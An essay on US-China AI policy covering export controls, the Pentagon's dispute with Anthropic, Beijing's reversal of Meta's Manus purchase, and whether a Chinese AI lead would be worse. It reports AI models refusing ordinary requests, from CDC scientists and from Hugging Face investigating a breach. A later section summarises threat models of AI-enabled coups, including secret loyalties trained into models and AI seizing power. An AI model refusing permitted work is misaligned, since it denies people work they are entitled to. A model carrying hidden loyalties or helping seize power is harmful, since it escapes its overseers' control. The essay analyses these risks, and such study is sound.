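### What export law can still reach

An export licence works when a seller has something the buyer cannot get elsewhere, which is no longer the case once a developer publishes a model's weights. The exemption for published information also applies, and Zhipu's weights were never an American secret. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints.

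One such point comes before training, when a developer needs chips. Chip limits cannot stop a hacker from running GLM-5.3 on one server, but they can delay or weaken its successors. A second point is access to the American models that Chinese companies distil, though the June order on Fable 5 left open whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A third is publication by American developers, where a licence requirement would face a First Amendment challenge.

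The Entity List does little to stop distillation. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, which makes it harder for the company to buy American chips. But Zhipu has since built GLM-5.3 and, according to the three agencies, taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Adding DeepSeek or Moonshot to the list would probably have similar results, unless courts accept that Claude's answers are exports.

Washington has more power over American buyers. The House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure. Contractors would have to know what their software contains, so the chairmen also want a standard for tracing models' origins and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, which are not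 binding unless Congress or the administration adopts them. Like the chip bills, H.R. 8283, a House bill aimed at distillation, will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

Another option is to offer companies a better alternative to Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Low-cost American models would meet the demand that the House report documents,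 whereas a ban alone would leave companies with higher bills. But a capable American open-weight model would be as easy to misuse as a Chinese one.

### The case for Chinese open weights

In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), even the chairmen concede that American companies have good reasons to use these models. People who welcome the models argue more broadly that a few American companies sell the best AI and decide who may use it, for what and at what price. A free model that is almost as good limits what those companies can charge, and gives a hospital in Nairobi or a start-up in Ohio a system it can inspect, alter and run on its own machines. No foreign government can switch that system off the way Washington in effect switched off Fable 5.

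Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a recent breach after American models' safeguards blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu makes the same case for GLM-5.3, and offers to scan open-source projects for vulnerabilities. But finding a vulnerability takes much less time than getting every user to install the patch. Anthropic says that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models reached attackers. An immediate public release would have given those partners no head start, and Zhipu gave its own partners only two weeks.

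Chinese motives for giving models away are partly commercial and partly political. The State Council wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China in its title of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick used the same word to defend selling American chips to China. Published weights create a weaker dependence than chips do, because the supplier cannot take them back.

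The supplier can, however, withhold the next version. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with Chinese developers. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts expected Beijing to change its rules on open models soon because the models were getting close to the frontier. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Foreign users would keep the models they had downloaded, but at the current rate of progress those would look dated within a year. Such a restriction would also prevent the publication of the strongest Chinese hacking tools, which Washington has no legal means to prevent.

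## How law restrains each state in disputes with technology companies

Both governments have far more power over companies at home than over each other's, and in 2026 each used it against a technology company. The Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from military business, and Anthropic challenged this in two courts and won in one. Beijing made Meta give up Manus, a start-up that Meta had already bought. Meta complied, though it insisted that the purchase was legal.

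### Anthropic's two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human deciding that it should. These limits were only contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not alter or shut off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

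That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone and that lawmakers had not foreseen AI when they wrote surveillance law. For example, American agencies can lawfully buy people's location records from data brokers, but until recently nobody had enough analysts to read them all. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

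On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that the government needed it.

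After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation that followed was much narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying sensitive Pentagon systems. Government lawyers conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

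The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they have no say over Anthropic's executives, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier that may object halfway through a mission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic had expected the military to phone it in real time for an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* and stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, which everyone agreed the Pentagon could do, but they do not explain why the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

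### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two different supply chain laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
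| Court | One federal district judge, Rita Lin | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | August 27: the measures were illegal | September 25: the exclusion was legal, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban, the boycott by contractors and the first designation | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by doing so without fair process. The whole official rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" in Claude, a claim the government later dropped. Two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." By April the National Security Agency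 had reportedly begun to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could do this through a new version of the model. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, and refusals can obstruct work even when the developer means no harm. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that its ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its scientists' prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

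The Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. OpenAI or Google could also train a future model to refuse orders. Anthropic differed because it had refused the Pentagon's terms and publicly criticised its views, and the two courts disagree about which caused the exclusion. Lin thought it was the criticism, which the Constitution protects. The appeals court thought it was the refusal, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). A customer may ordinarily drop a supplier over contract terms, but Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which referred to "arrogance" and a "woke company", are hard to read as a procurement decision.

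The appeals judges also gave much more weight to the executive's judgement in wartime. In April they declined to suspend the exclusion. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that they weighed "contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. At the May hearing, the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

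On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and in mid-November the request was still pending. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling leaves any American company open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

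For now, Anthropic can sell to most of the government and to defence contractors' civilian businesses, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work. Lin suspended the measures before her within a month of Trump's announcement, and by August the government had obeyed that order for more than five months. Anthropic also had many public supporters, including 149 former judges, retired officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Even Calvert (2026), at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticised the Pentagon's case as flimsy in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*.

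The courts had no power to protect the two limits themselves. Since January Hegseth has required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A large customer can get most of what it wants by choosing suppliers that accept its terms.

### Ant Group and Manus

The best-known Chinese dispute of this kind began on October 24, 2020, when Jack Ma, the founder of Ant Group, told an audience of senior officials in Shanghai that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality and that its regulators were stifling innovation. Ant, which runs the payment app Alipay, was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong that November and expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous listing had raised.

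On November 2 the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives to a "regulatory interview", a meeting at which Chinese officials tell a company what they want changed. The same day, regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant kept only about 2% of its consumer loans on its own books. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. It used a provision that lets it halt a listing after a major event, and cited the interview and the changed rules. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

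Regulators had good reason to worry about Ant. It earned fees on loans while the banks carried almost all the risk, which gave it little incentive to turn away bad borrowers. But the securities regulator had cleared the Shanghai listing less than two weeks before, knowing how Ant lent, and the 30% rule was still a draft. Ant apologised to investors and promised to comply. It reorganised under the central bank's supervision, Ma gave up control in January 2023, and that July regulators fined the company and its subsidiaries about $1 billion. No court considered whether officials had punished Ma for his speech, the question Lin answered in Anthropic's case.

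Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, tried to leave China before its sale to Meta. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It rebranded as a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately, although Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

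Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus in the spring of 2026 on national security grounds. Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* says the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, reportedly ordered the deal reversed. By June Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus announced that it was independent again and would delete some users' data from the months under Meta. The state newspaper China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a high-profile deal.

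The commission runs China's security reviews of foreign investment together with the commerce ministry, so it probably acted under the Foreign Investment Law of 2019. Article 35 of that law makes security review decisions final, and China's law on suing officials doesn't allow suits over decisions that another statute makes final. If the commission did act under the 2019 law, Meta had nowhere to appeal. Meta also had a commercial reason to give in, because Chinese advertisers paid it about $18 billion in 2024.

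American law is partly similar. A government committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and courts cannot review the president's decision to block one. In 2012 Barack Obama ordered the Chinese-owned company Ralls to give up four wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. Ralls sued, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The judges did not question Obama's security judgement, and the government later settled. Chinese law gives a company like Meta no comparable way to go to court to demand the evidence.

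### The Party and the courts

People and companies in China bring more than 200,000 suits against officials in a typical year, over matters such as land seizures and fines, and they win some of them. A foreign company with an ordinary contract dispute may find Chinese courts competent and fast.

Law restrains the Chinese state less when a case matters to the leadership. China's constitution protects courts from interference by government agencies, social organisations and individuals, but the list leaves out the Communist Party. Party committees for political and legal affairs supervise judges, prosecutors and police, and Party regulations issued in 2019 require the Party's "absolute leadership" over all of them. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. Chinese courts also cannot strike down a statute for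 violating the constitution.

The Ant and Manus cases are fairly pure examples of rule by law. Each body involved could point to a legal power, and the exchange cited the article it was using. But the leadership decided the outcome, because no institution could have ruled against it and expected officials to comply.

### Compelling companies to help

American politicians often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law as proof that every Chinese company is an arm of the state. The article requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for such help.

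Legal experts disagree about how much this compels a company to do. In 2018 Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that no Chinese law lets the state make companies plant backdoors in telecommunications equipment. Jeremy Daum, an expert on Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreigners read too much into a vague statement of principle. He points out that another article of the same law requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, replied to Huawei in 2019 that the wording hardly matters, because a company has no independent court in which to challenge an agency that asks for more than the law allows.

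Clarke has the better argument, though it also means that repealing Article 7 would change little. The risk to a user of Chinese AI depends on where the data goes. DeepSeek's app sends conversations to servers in China, where officials can demand them, but a company that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines in Ohio sends DeepSeek no data.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can also order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets, of whom there were roughly 290,000 in 2024. The companies must keep the orders secret. Europeans who worry about Chinese access to their data have some reason to worry about American access as well.

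Companies can fight such orders, with mixed results. Yahoo refused to comply with an earlier version of the programme in 2007, lost in secret proceedings, and faced fines of $250,000 a day if it kept refusing. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would unlock a dead gunman's iPhone for the FBI. It argued its case openly in court and in the press until the FBI found another way into the phone and withdrew. No Chinese company has publicly fought an intelligence demand like this. Secrecy also weakens the American system. For years the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An ordinary appeals court found the collection unlawful, and Congress ended it, only after Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

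Emergency laws give presidents further powers, and American law has recently restrained Trump unevenly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise the sweeping tariffs he had based on it. A year earlier, the same court had unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Trump declined to enforce that law for a year while he arranged a sale, and his attorney general promised Apple and Google that they would not face penalties for ignoring it. No court stopped this. Often nobody has the right to sue when a president breaks the law by failing to act, as someone would if he broke it by acting.

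### Scores for the rule of law

The World Justice Project, an American non-profit organisation, scores countries' legal systems from 0 to 1, using surveys of households and of legal experts.

| Year of index | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.74 (18th of 113) | 0.48 (80th of 113) |
| 2024 | 0.69 (26th of 142) | 0.47 (95th of 142) |

The American score fell again in the 2025 edition. The gap between the countries is still wide, and it narrowed between 2016 and 2024 only because the American score fell by more than China's.

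The overall score is a poor measure of whether law restrains the state in these disputes. It is a simple average of eight parts, including constraints on government power, order and security, corruption, and civil justice. If the American score for constraints fell by 0.16, a very large drop, the overall score would fall by only 0.02. China scores high on order and security and very low on constraints, so its average overstates how far law binds the leadership. Surveys are also unreliable where people are afraid to criticise officials. And the index measures the rule of law in a country generally, whereas a company facing Hegseth or the planning commission needs to know how courts behave in national security cases, where judges in both countries defer most to the government.

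### Rules for AI developers

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before opening the chatbot to the public. The chatbot's answers must reflect "core socialist values". Officials check this using a 2024 technical standard, under which the developer assembles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

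These rules mainly cover the output that models give the public. They exempt research systems that the public cannot use, so a company could build a dangerous model for its own use without registering it. Beijing has discussed a general AI law for years. In November 2026 the planning commission, which reportedly reversed the Manus sale, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

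The main American rules come from the states. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would cover the imagined training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. New York has passed a similar law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

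No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. On December 4, 2026, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described three proposals in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. That would bring American practice closer to China's, although in the United States a developer could challenge a refusal before an independent judge. Such a law could also provide the statutory process that Anthropic called for after the June order on its models.

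Neither country's rules for developers limit how the government itself may use a model. Anthropic tried to set two narrow limits through its contract, and the Pentagon rejected them.

### If officials can no longer refuse

Courts have no army to enforce their orders, and Lin's worked because officials in a dozen agencies obeyed them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for this kind of cooperation has always limited what leaders can do. A ruler who wants to arrest opponents or ignore an election result needs soldiers, police, clerks and engineers, and some of them may refuse, stall or tell the press. The paper argues that AI could remove this limit by doing these people's work.

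If an illegal plan needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all 50 go along is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real refusals are not independent, since one colonel's refusal can embolden others and one arrest can silence them, but a plan that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

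Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group take power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model during training, which might then spread to every agency that used the model and even to the models it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones. The people taking power might be heads of government, generals or executives of an AI company.

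Soldiers and police can check a leader's power by being reluctant to carry out orders, and some fear that AI could remove this check. When South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end it. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. A drone or software agent would not hold back in this way unless someone had trained it to.

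The Pentagon dispute matters beyond one contract because mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are two of the tasks for which a government most needs many people's cooperation. Using AI for them could therefore remove the most people who might refuse. The phrase "all lawful uses" describes only what the customer has promised to do. A model with no limits of its own would carry out unlawful orders as well as lawful ones, and the harm might be done before a judge heard of it.

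A company's veto is a doubtful replacement for a soldier's refusal to obey, however, because it would let a few executives decide what an elected government can do with its own equipment. Davidson and colleagues, who also worry about executives, recommend that developers and governments agree on rules in advance, train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and avoid relying on a single supplier. Congress could write such rules into law for the armed forces, binding both the company and the president. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that built in such refusals on its own initiative would risk exclusion.

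Their argument has weak points. If Jeffrey Ding is right that institutions adopt new technology slowly, replacing an army or a civil service with AI would take many years and give opponents plenty of warning. AI could even strengthen the law, because a system trained to refuse illegal orders cannot be frightened or bribed and would behave the same way in every office that used it. But someone has to decide which orders the system is trained to treat as illegal, and whoever controls its training could change that quietly.

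The United States has more to lose from replacing officials and soldiers with obedient machines, because more of its restraint on government depends on officials who obey judges rather than their superiors. In China the courts cannot stop the leadership, so the restraint that exists is weaker and comes from the officials and soldiers themselves. Local officials routinely stall on orders they dislike, and in May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party imprisoned him and sent his army in under another commander, whom it would not have needed if the troops had been obedient machines.

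China's Party leaders have their own reason to inspect AI systems for secret loyalties, since a model secretly loyal to one general or one company's founder would threaten Xi as much as anyone. They have much less interest in building systems that would refuse an illegal order from the top.

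## Would a Chinese lead be worse than an American one?

American courts and voters can overrule their government, while no institution in China can overrule the Party leadership. That is a good reason to prefer living in the United States, but most people live in neither country. Since 2024 several writers have asked whether these people would be worse off if China led in AI. Most of this discussion has appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The writers' conclusions range from a fairly confident preference for an American lead to near indifference. Much of their disagreement comes from different expectations about how much power the leading country would gain.

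### How much power a lead would bring

The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody came to rule the world by developing electricity first. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander expects AI to follow the same pattern, with a country two years behind having only slightly worse AI, unless AI starts improving itself so fast that a country six months ahead gains fusion power and starships overnight.

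People who worry more about the race usually have a decisive strategic advantage in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* uses the same definition. A country with such an advantage could create what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

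One route to this is military. AI might help a country find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer deterred anyone. In his contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if the AI were far more capable than humans.

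Forethought, a research group, considers how a country could come to dominate economically without aggression. If two economies both grow by 30% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, the larger one grows faster and could eventually outproduce the rest of the world combined.

*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that any country would get that far ahead. Advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it, because followers can learn from the leader's models. No company can yet protect its secrets from a determned foreign intelligence service, and a frightened rival might resort to sabotage. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, leaves open whether an early lead would fade as rivals imitate the leader or let the leader entrench itself. The lag of four to nine months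 that most tests find today is clearly the kind that fades with imitation.

A country that reached very powerful AI first would have to stop everyone else from catching up if it wanted to stay ahead. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* questions what supporters of a race think they would gain by beating a rival and then letting it catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the plan in which the winner forcibly shuts down all other AI programmes. Anyone who wants a permanent American lead is therefore also asking the United States to coerce China, and probably India and France too, for as long as the lead lasts.

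### Why an outsider might prefer the United States

Tomás B. (2025), who is neither American nor Chinese, asked this question in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* He doubted that AI would serve any government, but assumed for the sake of argument that it would serve the one that built it. He then considered what life would be like for a non-citizen under each, and found it far from obvious that he should support either.

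The most persuasive answers in the long discussion that followed were about noticing and correcting mistakes. China's censorship makes it less likely that the world would hear about a dangerous accident or a reckless decision there. American voters, judges, reporters and non-profit organisations can all get in the way of a president or a company that tries to use early AI to seize power. The United States also has far more people working on misalignment, which means an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. (A Chinese debate about this exists, as another reader pointed out, and it sometimes extends to human extinction.)

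Another argument for an American lead is that, if AI served the nation that built it, a nation of immigrants would probably count more people abroad as its own. People in Lagos or Manila may well have relatives who vote in the United States, but almost certainly have none with any influence in Beijing.

Some readers preferred a Chinese lead. One expected China's government to share AI's wealth more equally, since American productivity gains have gone mostly to the rich. Another replied that Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that an American majority whose jobs had disappeared could vote for a different economic system within four years. A further argument is that the United States would be more likely to impose itself on the whole world, because Americans believe their values are right for everybody, while a Chinese government might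 be content to let foreigners keep customs it considers inferior.

The best objection in the thread is that the real choice is more like whether China gets AI three to six months after the United States or six to 12 months after, rather than which of the two countries has it. That makes the difference between their political systems much less important, unless those few months are enough for a decisive advantage.

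Delaney, an Australian who works on international AI governance, supposed that a Chinese lead would be worse. The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025) examines what China would do with control of the long-term future, and begins by discounting some of the usual complaints. It argues that the Party represses people partly because it fears losing power. A government that nobody could overthrow might let its citizens say what they liked and only stop them from using violence. Alexander makes the same argument about the camps in Xinjiang, which he thinks Beijing built because it feared a revolt.

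This seems too hopeful, and Delaney is not confident of it either, because dictatorships have rarely loosened their control once they were secure. Beijing also has motives other than fear of revolt, since it has restricted video games and boy bands, which posed little threat to its rule.

Delaney expects people in a Chinese-led future to live fairly well, but thinks the larger loss would be in moral progress. Over recent centuries people have come to care about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and Delaney credits most of this change to the West. A society where people can argue freely is more likely to discover what else it has got wrong. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture and does far better in this respect, so Delaney blames the Party's system of government, not Chinese values. The essay concludes that an American lead would be better. Delaney later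 said he was fairly confident of this by his own values but quite uncertain how large the difference is.

One reader asked whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy once it had such powerful AI. Delaney replied that a country at risk of backsliding was better than one that was already autocratic. That is true, but how much better depends on how large the risk is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Delaney attributes the American advantage to free debate, but the few people in charge of an AI strong enough to dominate China might no longer have to tolerate it.

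### Why it might matter less

The essay *China won't win the AI race*, published on LessWrong in June 2026, discusses how much worse a Chinese win would be. It is by a citizen of an American ally who initially assumed that China must not win, but reconsidered after hearing an interview with the political scientist Victor Shih. A party obsessed with staying in power has good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, so a low opinion of its motives is a reason to trust it more to guard against this particular danger.

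As evidence that Beijing would slow down, the essay cites its refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips and its publicising of court rulings against firing workers to replace them with AI. It also notes that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. None of this is strong evidence of caution. Beijing kept out the H200 to help Huawei, and the rulings are about jobs. These decisions do show that the Chinese government will put other goals ahead of the fastest possible progress, but it could do that and still ignore a warning about a dangerous model.

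Shih's argument also depends on bad news reaching the top. The essay cites Chernobyl, where officials had reasons to hide problems from their superiors. A worried engineer in China would have to report privately to the Party and hope that it listened, whereas an American engineer could go to the newspapers.

The essay then discusses the American government's use of AI in wars, its attempt to punish Anthropic, and its poor record of sharing national wealth. It also cites a Gallup poll in which the world's net opinion of both countries' leadership was negative. The essay ends much more ambivalent than it began, though the author, as a citizen of an allied country, still expects to be slightly happier with an American win.

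A reader objected that the Party could use AI to enforce loyalty and automate ideological conformity, perhaps better than human officials do. The author admitted being vague about this. The gap is serious because a party obsessed with power has as much reason to build obedient AI to control its citizens as to fear disobedient AI. Shih's argument may mean that China would be less likely to lose control of its AI, but it also suggests that life would be worse if China kept control.

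Other writers think individual leaders matter more than countries. Several of Tomás B.'s readers would happily have chosen the United States of ten years ago but were unsure about President Trump. Alexander argues that whoever controls a world of near-limitless wealth only has to avoid being a sadist, and he thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all qualify. He would still prefer some rulers to others, but would not accept a lower chance of human survival to get the ones he prefers.

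### Which differences depend on a decisive advantage

The writers often switch between discussing a country that is some months ahead and one that rules everyone. Several of their arguments apply mainly to the second case.

| Consideration | If the lead is temporary | If the leader gains a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of citizens and minorities | Matters mostly inside each country | Could affect everyone |
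| Treatment of other countries | Matters, but they can turn to the rival | Matters more, because they have nowhere to turn |
| Ability to correct a bad ruler | Matters mostly inside each country | Matters to everyone |
| Care about misalignment | Matters to everyone | Matters to everyone |
| Risk of war | Matters if a rival fears what comes next | Greatest just before the leader gets there |
| Permanence of the outcome | Hardly matters | Matters most |

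Of the harms feared from a Chinese lead, only permanence depends entirely on a decisive advantage. The treatment of minorities in Xinjiang is terrible whoever leads in AI, and a Chinese lead of some months would do little to spread such treatment to a country like Chile. China could sell surveillance systems to other governments, as Anthropic fears, but it can also do this with older models.

Neither country has a reassuring record in its treatment of other countries. Critics of China point to Tibet, Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. An Indonesian who joined a similar discussion pointed to American support for General Suharto, during whose takeover at least 500,000 people were killed in 1965 and 1966. The past is an imperfect guide to how either country would use a lead in AI, because the United States has had the power to intervene almost anywhere since 1945 and China has not.

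Taking care to avoid misalignment matters even if no country ever dominates the others, because an AI system that escaped human control in Hangzhou or San Francisco could do harm anywhere. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a discussion from October 2025, one participant attributed about two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI seizing power and three fifths to a worse long-term future if humans stay in control. Another had noticed the same people giving the first reason in some conversations and the second in others, apparently depending on which would persuade the listener.

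A government may go to war merely because it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and states have done so before. Rendall and colleagues think war is less likely in this case, because leaders may dismiss such AI as science fiction and because both countries have nuclear weapons. But the danger would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a possible cause of war. Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that the danger comes largely from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so faster development might reduce it. Delaney could not say which country's lead would make war more likely. A country that is far behind has little chance of winning but may also be more desperate.

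### niplav's simulation

Someone who prefers an American lead still has to decide how much danger to accept to get one. The pseudonymous blogger niplav tried to work this out in 2024 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown from a range of possible values, repeats this many thousands of times, and averages the results. In *An AI race with China can be better than not racing*, human extinction is worth 0 and a careful international project that builds AI without time pressure is worth about 1. The table gives niplav's average guesses. The last column multiplies the chance of survival by the value.

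| Who builds powerful AI first | Chance of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, after the United States drops out | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

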